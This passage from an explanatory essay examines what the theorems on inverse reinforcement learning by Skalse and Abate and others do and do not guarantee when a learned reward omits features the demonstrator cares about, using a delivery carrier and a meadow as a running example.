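Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the candidate rewards, but they caution that this isn't straightforward, partly because the restricted set must still contain the true reward. They don't offer a way to check that it does.

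They recommend using IRL cautiously, examining learned rewards, combining IRL with other kinds of data, and planning as if the reward might be wrong. These precautions are sensible, but how much they help with an omission depends on the case. For example, examining the learned reward could expose the implausible cost of −0.5 per minute, but not an omission that leaves the cost at 1. Some of the planners they cite are designed to limit side effects, so one that could detect the disturbance might avoid the meadow even without information about why anybody would object to driving through it.

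### Do omitted features need a separate warning?

A neural network that takes camera images as input helps with the problem of short feature lists, because nobody has to decide in advance which features matter. A camera at the meadow would let the learner represent a penalty for disturbing cows, but not for disturbing birds that nest out of sight in the long grass.

But a richer class of rewards also includes strange ones that a short feature list may exclude, such as the reward that gave Ana −181 for entering the café and 200 for leaving it. A learner with more candidate rewards is more likely to be able to express the true reward, but it also has more wrong rewards that it could mistake for the true one.

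Another objection is that the negative theorems already give us reason to be careful. Skalse and Abate call their findings "a serious challenge to IRL in the context of preference elicitation", even though they assumed that the learner could express the true reward. If IRL can fail under such favorable conditions, we shouldn't trust it under worse ones.

I think this is the stronger objection, and it is a good reason not to rely on a learned reward without checking it.

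It is less useful as a guide to repairing one, because the negative theorems are about the discount factor, the transition function and small departures from the behavior model, and none of these is the carrier's problem. Each trip is a single choice, so the discount factor plays no role, and the learner has the right $\beta$ and the right travel times. After checking all of this, a designer could reasonably conclude that the warnings no longer applied, but the learner would still ignore the animals.

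### Six questions to ask about a theorem

1. What can the learner get wrong? Look for the two things that the theorem compares. Skalse and Abate compare two behavior models, $f$ and $g$, while Sprungk compares two priors. Whatever the two sides share, such as the set of possible rewards, is usually something the theorem takes as correct.

2. Where does the true reward have to be? Find the set of rewards the learner chooses from, which may appear in the definitions as $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ or $\Theta$, and check whether the true reward must belong to it.

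3. Which situations look the same to the learner? Think of two situations that the demonstrator would treat differently, and check that the learner's inputs differ between them, even if the theorem covers "all reward functions".

4. What counts as a small error? It could be a small distance between parameters, a nearly correct ranking of policies or a small loss from copying the demonstrator. The choice can decide whether any guarantee is possible. In the AIhub article, Skalse and Abate suggested measuring errors with EPIC, a widely used distance between reward functions. Their sensitivity paper explains why this wouldn't work. Moving reward among possible next states doesn't change behavior, but it can produce two rewards whose EPIC distance is as close to 1 as you like. None of the three standard behavior models could therefore guarantee an EPIC error below 1, even for a demonstrator who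 follows the model exactly.

5. Where will someone use the learned reward? Skalse and Abate show that a change in the starting state does no harm to their guarantees. If the transition function or discount factor changes, however, none of the standard models can guarantee even the right optimal policies, however accurate the model was. The walker's two reward functions, for example, would disagree if the slippery grid dried out.

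6. Does the bound change when a feature is missing? If no term in it depends on the omission, the theorem gives no protection. If there is such a term, ask who could put a number on it.

### What each result covers

In this table, the "learner's class" is the set of rewards the learner can return, and the "same environment" is the one where it observed the demonstrator.

| Result | Error covered | Where the true reward must lie | Setting | Omitted feature |
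|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and Abate, Theorem 3.1 | how often a Boltzmann demonstrator makes each mistake | learner's class | same environment, unlimited data | not covered |
| Theorems 3.2 and 3.4 | temperature parameter or entropy weight | learner's class | same environment, unlimited data | not covered |
| Theorem 3.3 | any departure from optimal behavior | learner's class | same environment, unlimited data | not covered |
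| Theorem 3.7 | discount factor or transition function | learner's class | unlimited data | not covered |
| Theorem 4.1 | behavior model, with fewer candidate rewards | the smaller set | same environment, unlimited data | not covered |
| Skalse and Abate, Theorem 1 | any part of the behavior model | learner's class | unlimited data | not covered |
| Theorems 2 and 3 | small changes in behavior | learner's class | unlimited data | not covered |
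| Theorems 4 and 5 | discount factor or transition function | learner's class | unlimited data | not covered |
| Skalse and Abate, Theorem 79 | none beyond the behavior model; adds a rule for choosing among rewards that fit | learner's class | unlimited data | not covered |
| Hong and colleagues, Theorem 2 | very small errors in the behavior model | learner's class | continuous actions, worst-case data | not covered |
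| Theorem 3 | average error in the behavior model | learner's class | log-concave policies | not covered |
| Bernstein–von Mises theorem | wrong prior | the prior's support | growing data, correct likelihood | not covered |
| Sprungk, Theorem 8 | changed prior | no requirement | both learners see the same data | bound too large to be informative |
| Abbeel and Ng, residual bound | reward the features can't fully express | any function of the state | learner matches feature averages | loss limited by the largest residual |
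| Haug and colleagues, Theorem 1 | features the learner can't see | weighted sums of the full feature list | learner matches the averages it can see | loss limited by the teaching risk |
| Ho and Ermon, exact matching | reward left undetermined | any function of the learner's states and actions | learner matches every state-action visit | no loss unless different situations share a state |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Theorem 2 | attributes missing from a fixed reward | may depend on unlisted attributes | full optimization, shared resources | large loss if the attribute can fall far enough |

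### Rewriting a claim

In the AIhub article, Skalse and Abate write that their results can determine "whether or not a given IRL method is robustly applicable in a given situation". Suppose a delivery company wants to use an IRL method to learn its carriers' preferences from a log of routes and travel times, and quotes this sentence to justify it.

The results behind the sentence allow the learner to be wrong about how carriers choose, but they require the true reward to be a function of the learner's states and actions. If the meadow has animals only on some days, the company's log doesn't show which days, so the reward of a carrier who minds disturbing them doesn't meet this requirement. Success means finding the right optimal policies or the right ranking of policies, with unlimited data and on the current road network, which a new bypass would change. The theorems don't measure the harm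 from leaving out the animals.

A more accurate version of the claim would be:

If an IRL method can express the demonstrator's true reward, these results identify which errors in its behavior model still let it infer a reward with the right optimal policies, or the right ranking of policies. They assume unlimited data and apply to the environment where the demonstrator acted.

The article explains that the results concern the behavior model and unlimited data, but readers have to work out the other two conditions from the mathematics. In one sentence, the company could write that the method tolerates some mistakes about how carriers choose, provided that the log records everything the carriers care about.
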